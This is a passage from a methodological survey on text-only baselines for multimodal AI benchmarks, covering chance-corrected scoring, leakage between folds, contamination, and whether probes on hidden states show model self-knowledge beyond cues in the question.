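Researchers who run an untrained model without the image have to decide whether to tell it that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues tested both options with GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks. In one condition, they removed the image and left the prompt unchanged. In the other, they told the model that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for its best guess and its reasons.

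GPT-5.1 scored higher on all three benchmarks when the image was missing and the prompt didn't mention it than when the prompt told the model to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored higher without the instruction to guess in 23 of 30 subjects and lower in five. Researchers often tell models to guess when looking for items that don't need the image, so they may underestimate how many of these items there are.

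*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proposes that when nothing indicates the image is missing, the model fills in the most likely image for the question and answers about that. For example, a question about a suspicious mole calls up a typical picture of melanoma. The paper also explains why training doesn't prevent this. If the image adds at most a small amount of information, ε, about the answer once the question is known, a model that ignores the image comes within ε of the lowest possible training loss. Training therefore does little to make the model use the image. Across the ten domains in the paper, the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points.

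The GPT-5.1 result is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The experiment covered one model and one wording, and the guessing prompt also asked for reasons, which may have affected the answers. Asadi and colleagues describe their view of the mechanism as an inference that needs further tests.

Naming the dataset in the prompt also improved Gemini 3 Pro's scores without images on two benchmarks. The prompts in the main experiment always named the dataset, so those blind scores include any advantage the name gives. The prompts in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) instead tell the model which inputs it lacks and ask for only the letter of the answer. This makes the conditions easy to compare, but the text-only scores will be too low if other models behave like GPT-5.1.

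Some researchers replace the missing image with another picture, which can change the answers. Lotfinia and colleagues tried removing the X-ray and replacing it with either random noise or a photograph of a cat. With no image, Gemma-4-26B refused to answer any question about whether a finding was present, whereas Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of them. With the noise or the cat, both models said "no" whenever they answered, so their accuracy in those conditions depends only on how many of the answered questions have "no" as the correct answer.

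*OpenMedReason* (2026), a medical benchmark, replaced the images with a blank image to verify that text alone can't solve the benchmark. Accuracy fell by roughly 25% for each of five models, but they kept much of their accuracy. A model trained on the questions might have kept even more.

A fine-tuned text-only model largely avoids these problems. Researchers train and test it on the same text-only format, so the lack of an image doesn't trigger refusals. When a blind run is the only option, researchers can at least report scores for both a silent prompt and an explicit one.

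### Leaks between folds

Cross-validation gives a lower bound only if the held-out items are new to the model. Many benchmarks have several questions about the same image or video, and one may help answer another. For example, VSI-Bench asks in what order objects first appear in a video. If the answer to one question shows that the lamp appears before the sofa and the television, a baseline trained on that question may recognize the same objects in another question and reuse the order. A model that takes the test normally can't do this, because it never sees the answers to the other questions.

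The remedy is a *grouped split*, which keeps all the questions about one scene in the same fold. When Brown and colleagues did this on VSI-Bench, the random forest's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, mostly because of the questions about order of appearance. The language model's gain from fine-tuning fell only from 17.9 points to 17.0. On CV-Bench, grouping by image lowered the forest's score by only 0.4 points. Brown and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without grouping.

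Items that share an image, video or passage belong in the same fold, as do exact copies of an item. Grouping by question template as well would be a mistake. "How many chairs are in this room?" may appear dozens of times with different videos, and the baseline should detect any skew in the answers. Putting all of these questions in one fold would hide that skew.

Hand-made features can leak answers even when the folds are sound. For example, a feature might record how often the correct answer to an item was also correct in the training folds. Calculating it requires looking up the answer that the baseline is supposed to predict. Brown and colleagues suggest testing for this by shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and calculating the features again. Any feature that changes depends on those answers and has to be removed.

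The first version of their paper, from November 2025, reported a random forest score of 75.5% on CV-Bench. The revised version excludes all such features and reports 56.1%. The leak may well account for much of the difference, and a baseline with this kind of flaw can easily make a benchmark look worse than it is.

### Baselines that have seen the test

If a pretrained baseline has already trained on the test items, its score comes partly from memorized answers and partly from real cues in the text. A model can get both kinds of points without the image, so both weaken a claim about visual understanding. Rewriting the options can remove a cue, but memorized items usually need replacing. The baseline's memorized answers also can't be used to predict how a model with different training data would do.

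One precaution is to use a model that is older than the benchmark. Qwen2.5-3B came out in September 2024, about nine months before ReXVQA, so it can't have been trained on the published questions. This safeguard is incomplete because the source material may be older than the questions. For example, the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD draws on MedPix, a free online database of medical cases, and a model could have been trained on those cases without being trained on the benchmark.

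Another precaution is to include a baseline with no pretraining, such as logistic regression or a random forest trained on word counts. Anything such a model learns must come from the items it trains on. Comparing a language model's scores before and after fine-tuning serves a similar purpose, since anything it had already memorized should raise both scores.

### Baselines that are too weak

A poor choice of baseline model can reverse the conclusion, and the easiest one to run is often a small model that the researchers already have. DeepSeek-R1-7B, one of two text-only models that Lotfinia and colleagues included, scored 40.7% on the full set of X-ray questions, worse than always answering "yes" (48.0%) or always answering "no" (52.0%). All five multimodal systems beat it, so if it had been the only baseline, each of them would have seemed to benefit from the X-rays.

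The other text-only model, MedGemma-27B-text, is larger and specializes in medicine. It scored 55.3%, outperforming two of the five multimodal systems. One of those two, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to every question about the X-rays.

Even the 55.3% depends on a scoring choice, because it covers only the 2,297 questions for which the model has a scored answer. Counting the other 251 as wrong would lower it to about 50%, below the score for always answering "no". Researchers should report how many items a baseline failed to answer, or require it to choose an option for every item.

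A preference for one answer position can also make a baseline too weak. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), five small multimodal models answered four-option medical questions without the images. Two of them, InternVL2-2B and SmolVLM2-2.2B, scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The other three scored between 32.3% and 36.5%, so the text did contain cues. The paper says the two weaker models default to the most frequent answer position. But always choosing the most frequent position of the correct answer would score at least 25%, so they more likely settled on a different one.

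Problems with the answer format can have the same effect. On CV-Bench, many of Qwen2-7B's zero-shot replies began with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave those replies the credit a random choice would earn. If they had marked them wrong, the gain from fine-tuning would have been about 18.4 points instead of 13.1, and the extra 5 points or so would have come from learning how to format an answer. Gains on CV-Bench also varied between about 13 and 18 points across repeated runs with the same settings, so a single run can't support a claim about a difference of two or three points.

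For most benchmarks, a reasonable minimum is the majority baseline for each question type, a simple classifier trained from scratch, and the strongest language model the researchers can afford to fine-tune. If fine-tuning is too expensive, a blind run of a leading model is better than a fine-tuned model too small to have learned the subject. The highest score on held-out items is the best available lower bound, provided the researchers haven't tried so many baselines that the top score is partly luck.

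## Calculating how much of the score the text explains

The next step is to compare the text-only score with the score of a full model, which also receives the intended signal. Suppose on a benchmark with four options per question, the full model scores 60%, the best text-only baseline scores 40%, and chance is 25%. The table shows three ways to compare these scores.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
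|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | full − text-only | 60 − 40 = 20 points |
| Uncorrected ratio, or mirage score | text-only / full | 40 / 60 = 67% |
| Chance-corrected share | (text-only − chance) / (full − chance) | 15 / 35 = 43% |

The raw gap is the full model's score minus the baseline's, in points. The two ratios estimate what share of the full model's score is available from the text.

All three measures depend on how good the baseline is. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried several methods on each of 115 video benchmarks. On 35 of them, a method that didn't use the video came within five points of Gemini 3.5 Flash's score with the video, or beat it. Gemini scored close to chance on some of these 35, so a small gap doesn't always mean that the answers can be worked out from the text.

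### Correcting for guesses

The mirage score includes lucky guesses, so it overstates the text's share of the score, especially when questions have few options. If the text gave no clues to the answers, the baseline in the example would still score 25% by guessing, and the mirage score would be 42% (25/60). With yes-or-no questions, it would be 83% (50/60).

Some exams deal with the same problem by deducting points for wrong answers. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) describes the Spanish exam for medical residents, in which a right answer earns three points and a wrong answer loses one. A random guess among four options therefore earns 3 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = 0 points on average.

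When items have different numbers of options, researchers can correct each one separately. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark about audiovisual arts, uses this formula:

item score = (a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and K is the number of options. A right answer always scores 1 point. A wrong answer scores −1/3 of a point when there are four options and −1 point when there are two.

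If we assume that a model either solves an item or picks an option at random, the corrected share is the number of items the text-only baseline solves divided by the number the full model solves. Out of 1,000 items, the baseline in the example would solve 200 and get 200 of the other 800 right by chance. The full model would solve about 467 and get about 133 of the other 533 right by chance. The corrected share is therefore 43% (200/467). This is an approximation, because real models can also rule out some options without solving the item.

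Correcting for chance can change which benchmark looks worst. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar, 2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks. Without the video, the model kept 51% of its accuracy on average, but only 29% after the correction. Before the correction, it kept more of its accuracy on QBench-Video (66%) than on EgoSchema (59%). After the correction, it kept less on QBench-Video (32%) than on EgoSchema (46%), because chance is 37.3% on QBench-Video and 20% on EgoSchema.

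The Mirage study's figure of 70–80% is an uncorrected ratio, given as the range of averages for four models. The averages for the six benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. If a model scored 75% on it with the images, coin flips would give a mirage score of 67% (50/75). Asadi and colleagues also report that accuracy without images was always higher than the accuracy that images added. This means little on a yes-or-no benchmark, because coin flips score 50% and images can add at most 50 points to that.

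The study gives enough detail to correct some of the ratios for guessing. On the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly without the images (47.9%) and scored 76.0% with them. Its mirage score is 63%, which falls to 45% after the correction. The correction lowers the ratio from 67% to 52% on MedXpertQA-MM and from 71% to 57% on MicroVQA, both of which have five options.

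Gemini 3 Pro's results on those two benchmarks give ratios just below 50%. This contradicts the claim that accuracy without images was always higher than the gain from images. The figures may come from different runs.

### Two numbers instead of one

A single share can hide how well the models did overall. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, therefore use two measures:

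Blind Gap = text-only − chance

Visual Gain = full − text-only

In the running example, the Blind Gap is 15 points and the Visual Gain is 20. Together they make up the 35 points that the full model scores above chance.

Korkut and colleagues applied these measures to four benchmarks of questions about traffic accident videos. The table shows the averages for four open models. The last column shows the corrected share, which is the Blind Gap divided by the sum of the two measures.

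| Benchmark | Without video (%) | With video (%) | Blind Gap | Visual Gain | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficQA | 30.9 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 11.8 | 33% |
| AccidentBench | 30.0 | 33.1 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 60% |
| VRU-Accident | 46.9 | 62.6 | 21.9 | 15.7 | 58% |
| MM-AU | 53.3 | 48.6 | 33.3 | −4.6 | 116% |

AccidentBench and VRU-Accident have almost the same corrected share, but for different reasons. On AccidentBench, the models score only about eight points above chance even with the video, so neither the text nor the video helps them much, whereas both help a lot on VRU-Accident.

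On MM-AU, the models do worse with the video, so the corrected share is above 100% and no longer makes sense as a share. One cause is that answers repeat, with a single phrase correct 234 times. One model's accuracy also fell each time the researchers raised the number of frames per video, from 8 to 64 and then to 256. A negative Visual Gain doesn't prove that the videos contain nothing useful, because a model that understands video better might still benefit from them.

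Formatting errors can distort both measures. In *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), GPT-4o scored 65.6 points higher with real images than with no image, but only 15.6 points higher than with a plain grey image. The test pairs images that have opposite correct answers to the same question, so a model that can't see them gets 50% if it answers consistently in the right format. Without an image, GPT-4o didn't use the required format and scored zero, so formatting accounted for 50 of the 65.6 points.

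### A training gain that mostly didn't need the video

Comparing scores with and without the signal can also help show what a model learned from training. The table gives the full results for LLaVA-Video-7B, the video model that Brown and colleagues fine-tuned on 10,000 questions like those in VSI-Bench.

| LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench | With video | Without video | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 10.8 |
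| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Change | +20.4 | +18.8 | +1.6 |

The score without the video rose 92% as much as the score with it (18.8/20.4), so the model could get most of the improvement without seeing the video. Without this comparison, a reader might conclude that the model had become much better at understanding space.

Some VSI-Bench questions ask for a number and have no answer options, so the majority baseline of 34.0 is a more useful comparison than chance. Before fine-tuning, the model scored only 2.7 points above this baseline with the video and 8.1 points below it without. After fine-tuning, it scored 23.1 points above the baseline with the video and 10.7 points above it without. The model had therefore learned more from the text than the most common answer to each type of question.

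The mirage score rose from 71% to 78%, even though the raw gap also grew. After training, the video added slightly more points, but the overall score was higher and the text could account for a larger share of it.

As with SNLI, the high score without the video doesn't show that the model ignores the video when it has it. A test of that needs questions whose wording doesn't give away the answer, which Brown and colleagues aimed to provide with their debiased version of VSI-Bench. The score without the video may also be too low, because the researchers trained the model with the video and removed it only for the test.

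### What the signal adds to the text

As a formula, the incremental gain from the signal is:

incremental gain = score(text + signal) − score(text)

In a blind run, the incremental gain is the same as the raw gap. The two can differ when the text-only baseline is a separate model. For example, a large multimodal model might beat a small text-only model on medical questions because it knows more medicine, even if the images don't help it. To measure the incremental gain, researchers need two predictors that differ only in whether they receive the signal. This is especially important for hidden states, where the gains are often small.

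Accuracy also misses changes in confidence. Suppose a predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 when it has only the text, and 0.8 when it also has the image. If it chooses the same answer both times, its accuracy doesn't change. We can measure the improvement as a fall in *surprise*, which is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer. Here surprise falls from 1 bit to 0.32 bits, so the image supplied 0.68 bits.

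*Conditional probing* (2021), a paper about measuring what probes can learn from hidden states, defines this quantity as an average over all items:

I(S → Y | T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | T, S)

T is the text, S is the signal and Y is the correct answer. H(Y | T) is the lowest average surprise that a given kind of predictor can reach from the text, and H(Y | T, S) is the lowest it can reach from the text and the signal together. The difference is the *usable information* in the signal, given the text, and it depends on the kind of predictor. For example, an encrypted photograph contains all the information in the original, but an ordinary image model can't use any of it.

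*Conditional probing* compares two predictors that both receive the text, one with the signal and one with zeros in its place, so the comparison measures only what the signal adds to the text. Scoring the text and the signal separately and subtracting one score from the other can miss this information. If the text supplies one bit about the answer and the signal supplies a different bit, their scores are equal and the difference is zero, even though the signal adds a bit that the text lacks.

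### Why the shares don't add up

If the text could account for 43% of the above-chance score, the remaining 57% is what the image adds once the model has the text. The image by itself could account for more than 57% if some of its information is also in the text, or for less if the two help only in combination.

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* divides the information about an answer into four parts:

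- Redundant information is in both the text and the image. For example, one question asks for the capital of Wyoming and comes with a map that highlights Wyoming.
- Some information is only in the text.
- Some information is only in the image.
- Synergistic information requires both. If a question asks for one number in a table, a model needs the question to know which number to read and the image to read it.

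A text-only baseline can use information that is only in the text and redundant information that is also in the image. We can't work out how much there is of each from the scores alone. In the running example, suppose a model that gets the image and the options, but not the question, scores 45%, which is 20 points above chance. The text-only baseline is 15 points above chance, and the full model is 35 points above. If we treat points like information, the text and the image could contribute 15 and 20 points separately. The same scores could also come from 5 points only in the text, 10 only in the image, 10 in both and 10 that need the combination.

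In *Multi-modal Data Spectrum*, Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2025) tested 23 visual benchmarks for both kinds of dependence. They replaced the image, the question, or both with ones from other items, and took a majority vote of three open models. When only the image was replaced, the models beat the random baseline by 34.9 points on AI2D (science diagrams), 26 on GQA (everyday scenes) and 11.4 on MMMU.

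Models given the right image and the wrong question beat the random baseline by 41 points on MMBench, a general visual benchmark. They could often do this by choosing the option that best matched the image. Several benchmarks designed to prevent text-only answers, including TextVQA, SEED-Bench and MMVP, had become partly solvable from the image alone. Only four of the 23 benchmarks seemed to need both the image and the question, and even on one of those four, questions about relative location were often answerable from the text alone.

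Whether an image-only score is a problem depends on what is being claimed. A model that picks the option matching the picture has recognized what is in it, so its score is some evidence of vision, but not that the model can use a question to decide what to look for.

Madaan and colleagues swapped images instead of blanking them because blank images are unnatural inputs and may cause unpredictable behavior. But a wrong image can mislead a model that would have answered correctly from the text, so their text-only scores may be too low. Blank videos made little difference in Piercy and colleagues' experiments, where the score with a black video was within about four points of the score with no video on all six benchmarks.

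### Looking at individual items

Total scores don't show which items a model answers correctly. The table gives two patterns that would both produce the running example's scores on 1,000 items.

| Result | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the image | 400 | 300 |
| Right only with the image | 200 | 300 |
| Right only without the image | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong both times | 400 | 300 |

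Adding the image never changes a right answer to a wrong one in pattern A, but it does so on 100 items in pattern B. Those items are worth reading because some may have misleading images or errors in the answer key.

Other correct answers will be lucky guesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of visual reasoning, tested GPT-6 Astra three times on each of 522 tasks with the images and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four all three times. On a question about which side of a player a hockey puck passed, it was right without the media and wrong on all three attempts with them. Repeated attempts don't filter out every lucky guess, because a model that always answers "no" without an image will be right on the same items every time.

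Researchers also need the item-level results to work out how uncertain the gap is. In one method, the *paired bootstrap*, they draw 1,000 items at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats and keeping each item's two results together, and recalculate the gap. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the gaps as the confidence interval. The interval would be about 20 ± 2.5 points for pattern A and about 20 ± 3.7 for pattern B. Treating the two scores as independent would give ± 4.3, because it ignores that the same items are easy or hard in both runs.

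The same method works for the corrected share, which is less certain than the gap. In pattern A, its interval would run from about 36% to 50%. Results for questions about the same video are not independent, so Piercy and colleagues resample whole videos.

*Item response theory* goes further and estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each item together. Exam designers have long used it for human test-takers. A standard version is:

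chance of a right answer = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

Here a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, split ability and difficulty into parts:

ability = base + image part + text part + joint part

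difficulty = base − help from image − help from text − help from having both

Each part counts only when the model has that input, and the joint parts count only when it has both. To estimate them, the researchers test every model with both inputs, with each input alone, and with neither. If most of the benefit comes from having both inputs, the item is a good test of whether a model can combine them. Their main method, M3IRT, also gives each part its own weight.

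Uebayashi and colleagues fitted M3IRT to the answers of 24 models on MMMU and MathVista, and 23 of those models on SEED-Bench. On MMMU, the best model had a high joint ability, whereas the next two relied mostly on text. The researchers also mixed real items with an equal number of spoiled ones, made by swapping the image, the text or both. When M3IRT selected half of the mixed MMMU items, 24% of its selection was spoiled, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice.

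M3IRT's estimates are a less reliable guide to what people would need to answer a question. Uebayashi and colleagues had crowd workers answer 200 questions from each benchmark with the image, the text or both. The correlation between M3IRT's estimates and the workers' gain from having both inputs was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista. But even with both inputs, the workers answered only 41% of the MMMU questions and 23% of the MathVista questions correctly, so these two comparisons are weak tests of the method.

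*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* includes a better test, with 3,000 items that people could solve when they had both inputs. Annotators labelled whether each item could be solved with the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together. Simple differences in accuracy between conditions matched these labels 42% of the time, compared with 56% for M3IRT, 61% for the paper's own method, and about 25% expected from random labels. Even the best method mislabels more than a third of items, so its estimates are safer for describing large groups of items than for deciding whether to remove a particular one.

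## Question difficulty as a shortcut when predicting whether a model will be right

A probe on a model's hidden states can predict which questions the model will get right by detecting how difficult each question is. The probe's success therefore doesn't by itself show that the model "knows what it knows", though researchers often draw that conclusion. Such self-knowledge would be useful, because a system that could tell when it lacked an answer could decline to give one or look it up.

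*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compares predicting from question difficulty to a teacher who expects a student to get every hard problem wrong. The teacher will often be right without watching the student. The hidden states support a claim of self-knowledge only if they contain information about the model's chances of being right that the teacher couldn't get from the question.

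Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, trained a small network on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text. The network predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly in all three attempts. On MMBench, its AUROC was 0.94. Only one of the five other methods they tested used an outside judge to assess the question. The judge, a language model that had not been trained on Qwen's results, scored 0.44, worse than guessing. We therefore don't know how much of the 0.94 a trained outside model could achieve from the question alone. On GSM8K, which contains only grade-school math problems, the network's AUROC was 0.67. This is what we would expect if much of the MMBench score came from differences between kinds of question, although success at math may be harder to predict for other reasons.

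Zhu and colleagues also found that a network trained on one model's hidden states did no better than chance on another's. Different models represent the same information with different vectors, so the network would probably fail even if both models' hidden states contained the same facts about the question. The failure is therefore weak evidence that each model has private information about itself.

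### How well difficulty alone can score

Suppose a model answers half of the items in a benchmark correctly 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. With 1,000 items, the expected results are:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 450 | 50 |
| Hard half | 150 | 350 |

Now take a predictor that knows only which half an item is in. It gives every easy item the same high score and every hard item the same low score. To find its AUROC, we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

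- The right answer is from the easy half with probability 450/600 = 0.75, and the wrong answer is from the hard half with probability 350/400 = 0.875. Both are true in 0.75 × 0.875 = 65.6% of pairs, and the predictor ranks these correctly.
- Both answers are from the same half in 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875 = 31.3% of pairs. These are ties, and each counts as half a success.

The AUROC is therefore 0.656 + 0.313/2 = 0.81. The predictor is correct on 80% of items, compared with 60% for always predicting "right". Yet it uses no information about the model's state and can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either half.

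For any predictor that only sorts items into two groups, the calculation simplifies to:

AUROC = 1/2 + 1/2 × (share of right answers that are easy − share of wrong answers that are easy)

If the two halves had success rates of 70% and 50%, the AUROC would be 0.60, and with rates of 90% and 10%, it would be 0.90. The AUROC depends heavily on how researchers mixed easy and hard items, so the same probe can look much better on one benchmark than on another.

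In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Qwen3-1.7B's success rates on the three categories of question were 62%, 33% and 20%. A similar calculation gives an AUROC of 0.68 for a predictor that uses only the category.

Real items have many levels of difficulty, so a finer measure of difficulty can give better predictions. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, asked six models to name words from their definitions, and counted a failure when none of a model's 21 attempts was acceptable. They then predicted each model's failures from how often the other five had failed on the same item. These predictions had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for probes on the model's own hidden states.

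This predictor requires running the other five models, so it isn't a text-only baseline. It may also benefit from similarities between the models, since four of the six are different sizes of Qwen2.5. But it uses nothing from the model whose failures it predicts, and it beats every probe. A simpler predictor that uses only four features of the item scored 0.60–0.61 in English and 0.73–0.75 in Chinese, where it also beat every probe. Xia and colleagues conclude that a probe can be a useful warning signal in practice, but they don't treat it as evidence that the model is reporting on its own state.

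### What makes some questions easier to get right

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, looked for such cues in popular sets of factual questions. The most obvious cue is the topic. ParaRel has about 25,000 short factual prompts on 31 topics, such as people's fields of work. In their tests, LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta, often got close to 0% or 100% of the prompts within a topic right, so a probe that recognizes the topic can predict most of the results.

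The format of the question matters too, because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose a model knows the answer to 40% of the questions in each format. It gets 40% of the open questions right, but 70% of the yes-or-no questions, because it guesses half of the remaining 60% correctly. If the benchmark has equal numbers of both, a predictor that only recognizes the format has an AUROC of 0.65.

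Mintaka, a set of 20,000 questions, has this problem. LLaMA-3-8B got 73% of its yes-or-no questions right, 55% of those asking for a person, place or other named thing, and 40% of those asking for a number. Seo and colleagues also give success rates for another set, HotpotQA, of 85% on questions that compare two things and 68% on the rest. These rates can't both be right for the whole set, because the same paper reports that the model got only 33% of all HotpotQA questions right.

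Incomplete answer keys have a similar effect. One ParaRel question asks which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the only accepted answer is "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, but a model that gives either answer is marked wrong. If many questions about fields of work have this flaw, a probe can learn to predict "wrong" for all of them because of errors in the answer key rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

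In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), even a classifier given only the number of tokens in the prompt predicted better than chance whether a model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests. The researchers therefore removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states and retrained the probe. This method can only control for cues that researchers have thought of and can measure.

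In an extreme case, the label doesn't depend on the model at all. The SelfAware dataset is meant to test whether models know the limits of their knowledge. It asks them to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Seo and colleagues point out that "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled unanswerable for every model, no matter what the model knows. Sorting these questions correctly takes reading comprehension, so a high score on SelfAware is not evidence of self-knowledge.

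Knowing one's weak subjects is arguably a kind of self-knowledge, but a teacher could also tell from past results that a student is bad at history. A classifier trained on a model's past results could identify the model's weak subjects in the same way. Seo and colleagues expect more from self-awareness. For example, a person who is weak in history but knows about Abraham Lincoln can usually tell, on hearing a question about Lincoln, that they know the answer.

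### Subtracting the score of a text-only predictor

Seo and colleagues estimate how much of a probe's score comes from the question with a method they call the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. It works as follows:

1. Ask LLaMA-3-8B every question and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the model's hidden state at the point where its answer begins. Train a small neural network on these vectors to predict whether the answer will be right. This network is the probe.
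3. Give the same questions to sBERT, a sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector that represents its meaning. It has 22.7 million parameters, about 350 times fewer than LLaMA-3-8B.
4. Train a second network of the same kind on sBERT's vectors, again to predict whether LLaMA's answer will be right.
5. Score both networks on held-out questions. The second network's score is the AQE. Subtract it from the probe's score to estimate what the probe gets from LLaMA's own state.

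The reasoning is that sBERT can identify a question's topic and format but is too small to store many facts. It should therefore capture what anyone could see in the question, without sharing LLaMA's particular gaps in factual knowledge.

Seo and colleagues give AUROC out of 100. On ParaRel, the probe scored 88.8, only 6.2 points more than the text-only network, a tiny encoder without access to the model's hidden states, which scored 82.6. By the chance-corrected share, the text could account for 84% of the probe's score above chance (32.6/38.8). A reader who saw only the 88.8 might therefore overestimate how well the model recognizes what it knows.

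They then trained the networks on 15 of the topics and tested them on the other 16. The text-only network's score fell to 57.6 and the probe's to 70.3. The difference between them rose to 12.8 points, but the probe's score dropped by more than 18 points, so much of its original score probably depended on topics it had seen in training.

The table shows results for all four question sets on which they tried such changes. Explain, their own set, asks for an explanation of a person (such as Simone Biles), place or work.

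| Questions | Text only | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 82.6 | 88.8 | 6.2 |
| ParaRel, new topics in the test | 57.6 | 70.3 | 12.8 |
| HotpotQA | 70.1 | 80.6 | 10.4 |
| HotpotQA, no comparison questions | 55.4 | 73.2 | 17.8 |
| Mintaka | 66.7 | 77.1 | 10.4 |
| Mintaka, no yes-or-no or number questions | 64.1 | 75.7 | 11.6 |
| Mintaka, the same with new topics in the test | 61.6 | 72.8 | 11.2 |
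| Explain | 69.4 | 84.7 | 15.3 |
| Explain, new topics in the test | 61.9 | 68.6 | 6.7 |

Two of these differences don't match the paper's. For HotpotQA, one of its tables gives a text-only score of 70.1 and another gives 68.4. The lower figure is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the score for HaluEval, a different set of questions. Seo and colleagues subtract 68.4 from the probe's score and get 12.2 points instead of 10.4. For Mintaka, they report a difference of 8.5 points, which implies a text-only score of about 68.6, but both of their tables of text-only scores give 66.7.

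These corrections matter for one of their conclusions, that the probe uses the model's own state more once researchers reduce the shortcuts. The difference grows on ParaRel and HotpotQA, but it barely changes on Mintaka and falls by more than half on Explain. The text-only score still drops on all four sets when researchers remove known shortcuts, though it stays above chance.

The problem persists with a larger model. For LLaMA-3-70B on ParaRel, the text-only network scored 86.0 and the probe scored 89.9. When the test included new topics, they scored 53.3 and 68.7.

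### Problems with the subtraction

The method assumes that a probe's score is roughly the sum of one part from the question and one from the model's state, but the two parts overlap. A question about a famous person is easy partly because the model has read a lot about that person, so the question and the model's state both indicate that the answer will probably be right. Subtracting the question's part credits all of this shared information to the question.

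In the example with two halves, difficulty alone scores 81, so even a perfect probe would beat it by only 19 points. On ParaRel, a probe could beat the text-only network by at most 17.4 points, and the actual probe beat it by 6.2, or 35% of the possible gain. With new topics, the possible gain was 42.4 points, and the probe achieved 12.8, or 30%. The larger gain on new topics may therefore just reflect the lower baseline.

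The opposite error is also possible, because a small encoder may miss signs of difficulty that a stronger model would detect. An sBERT embedding can indicate that a question is about a painter, but it may not encode whether the painter is famous. If LLaMA's hidden states do encode fame, the probe's success will be attributed to self-awareness, although anyone who knows about art could have made the same prediction.

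On trivia questions, a text classifier beat the probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues for five of the six models. The classifier used a much stronger text model, an OpenAI model that turns each question into a vector of 3,072 numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.852 from the text and 0.804 from the hidden states. Subtracting the text score from the hidden-state score would give the model a self-awareness of −4.8 points, which makes no sense. The probe was deliberately simple, so a better one might have beaten the classifier. But the result makes it unclear whether the 6.2 points on ParaRel would remain with a better text model, which Seo and colleagues didn't test.

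Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues still see evidence of self-knowledge in their probe's better results on new kinds of question. On questions about people's birth years, for example, the probe scored 0.722 for Llama 3.1 8B and the text classifier scored 0.630. But the text classifier had trained only on trivia, so it could not learn which birth years are hard. For Mistral 7B, the correct birth-year answers that the probe scored highest were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The hidden states may simply indicate how famous someone is better than the question's wording does, and fame is a fact about the person, not the model. A fairer comparison would train a text classifier on the birth-year questions too.

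The probe's advantage also depends on the baseline and the measure. In the ParaRel test with new topics, the text-only network correctly predicted whether LLaMA's answer was right 55.1% of the time, less than the 60.5% from always predicting "right". The probe's accuracy was 66.8%. That is 11.7 points above the text-only network but only 6.4 above the constant prediction, so the failed baseline made the probe look better. On HotpotQA without comparison questions, the probe's advantage is 17.8 points in AUROC but 0.3 in accuracy. The two measures can differ because accuracy depends on where a predictor sets its cut-off between "right" and "wrong", but a gap this large is a reason to report both.

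Finally, the text-only network does get some information about LLaMA, because it trains on LLaMA's right and wrong answers. It can learn, for example, that LLaMA is weak on questions about fields of work. The subtraction therefore separates what someone could learn from the question and the model's past results from what only the hidden states contain. That is a reasonable way to test for self-knowledge, as long as nobody assumes the text-only part is the same for every model.

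### One model predicting another's success

If a model has private knowledge of its own abilities, it should predict its own success better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested this with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two models of similar size. They graded each model's answers to the MMLU questions, then fine-tuned both models to predict, from the question alone, whether a named model would answer correctly. They trained each predictor on about 10,000 questions and tested it on about 3,500 others.

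| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama's results | AUROC on Llama's results | Accuracy on Qwen's results | AUROC on Qwen's results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 82.8% | 0.732 |
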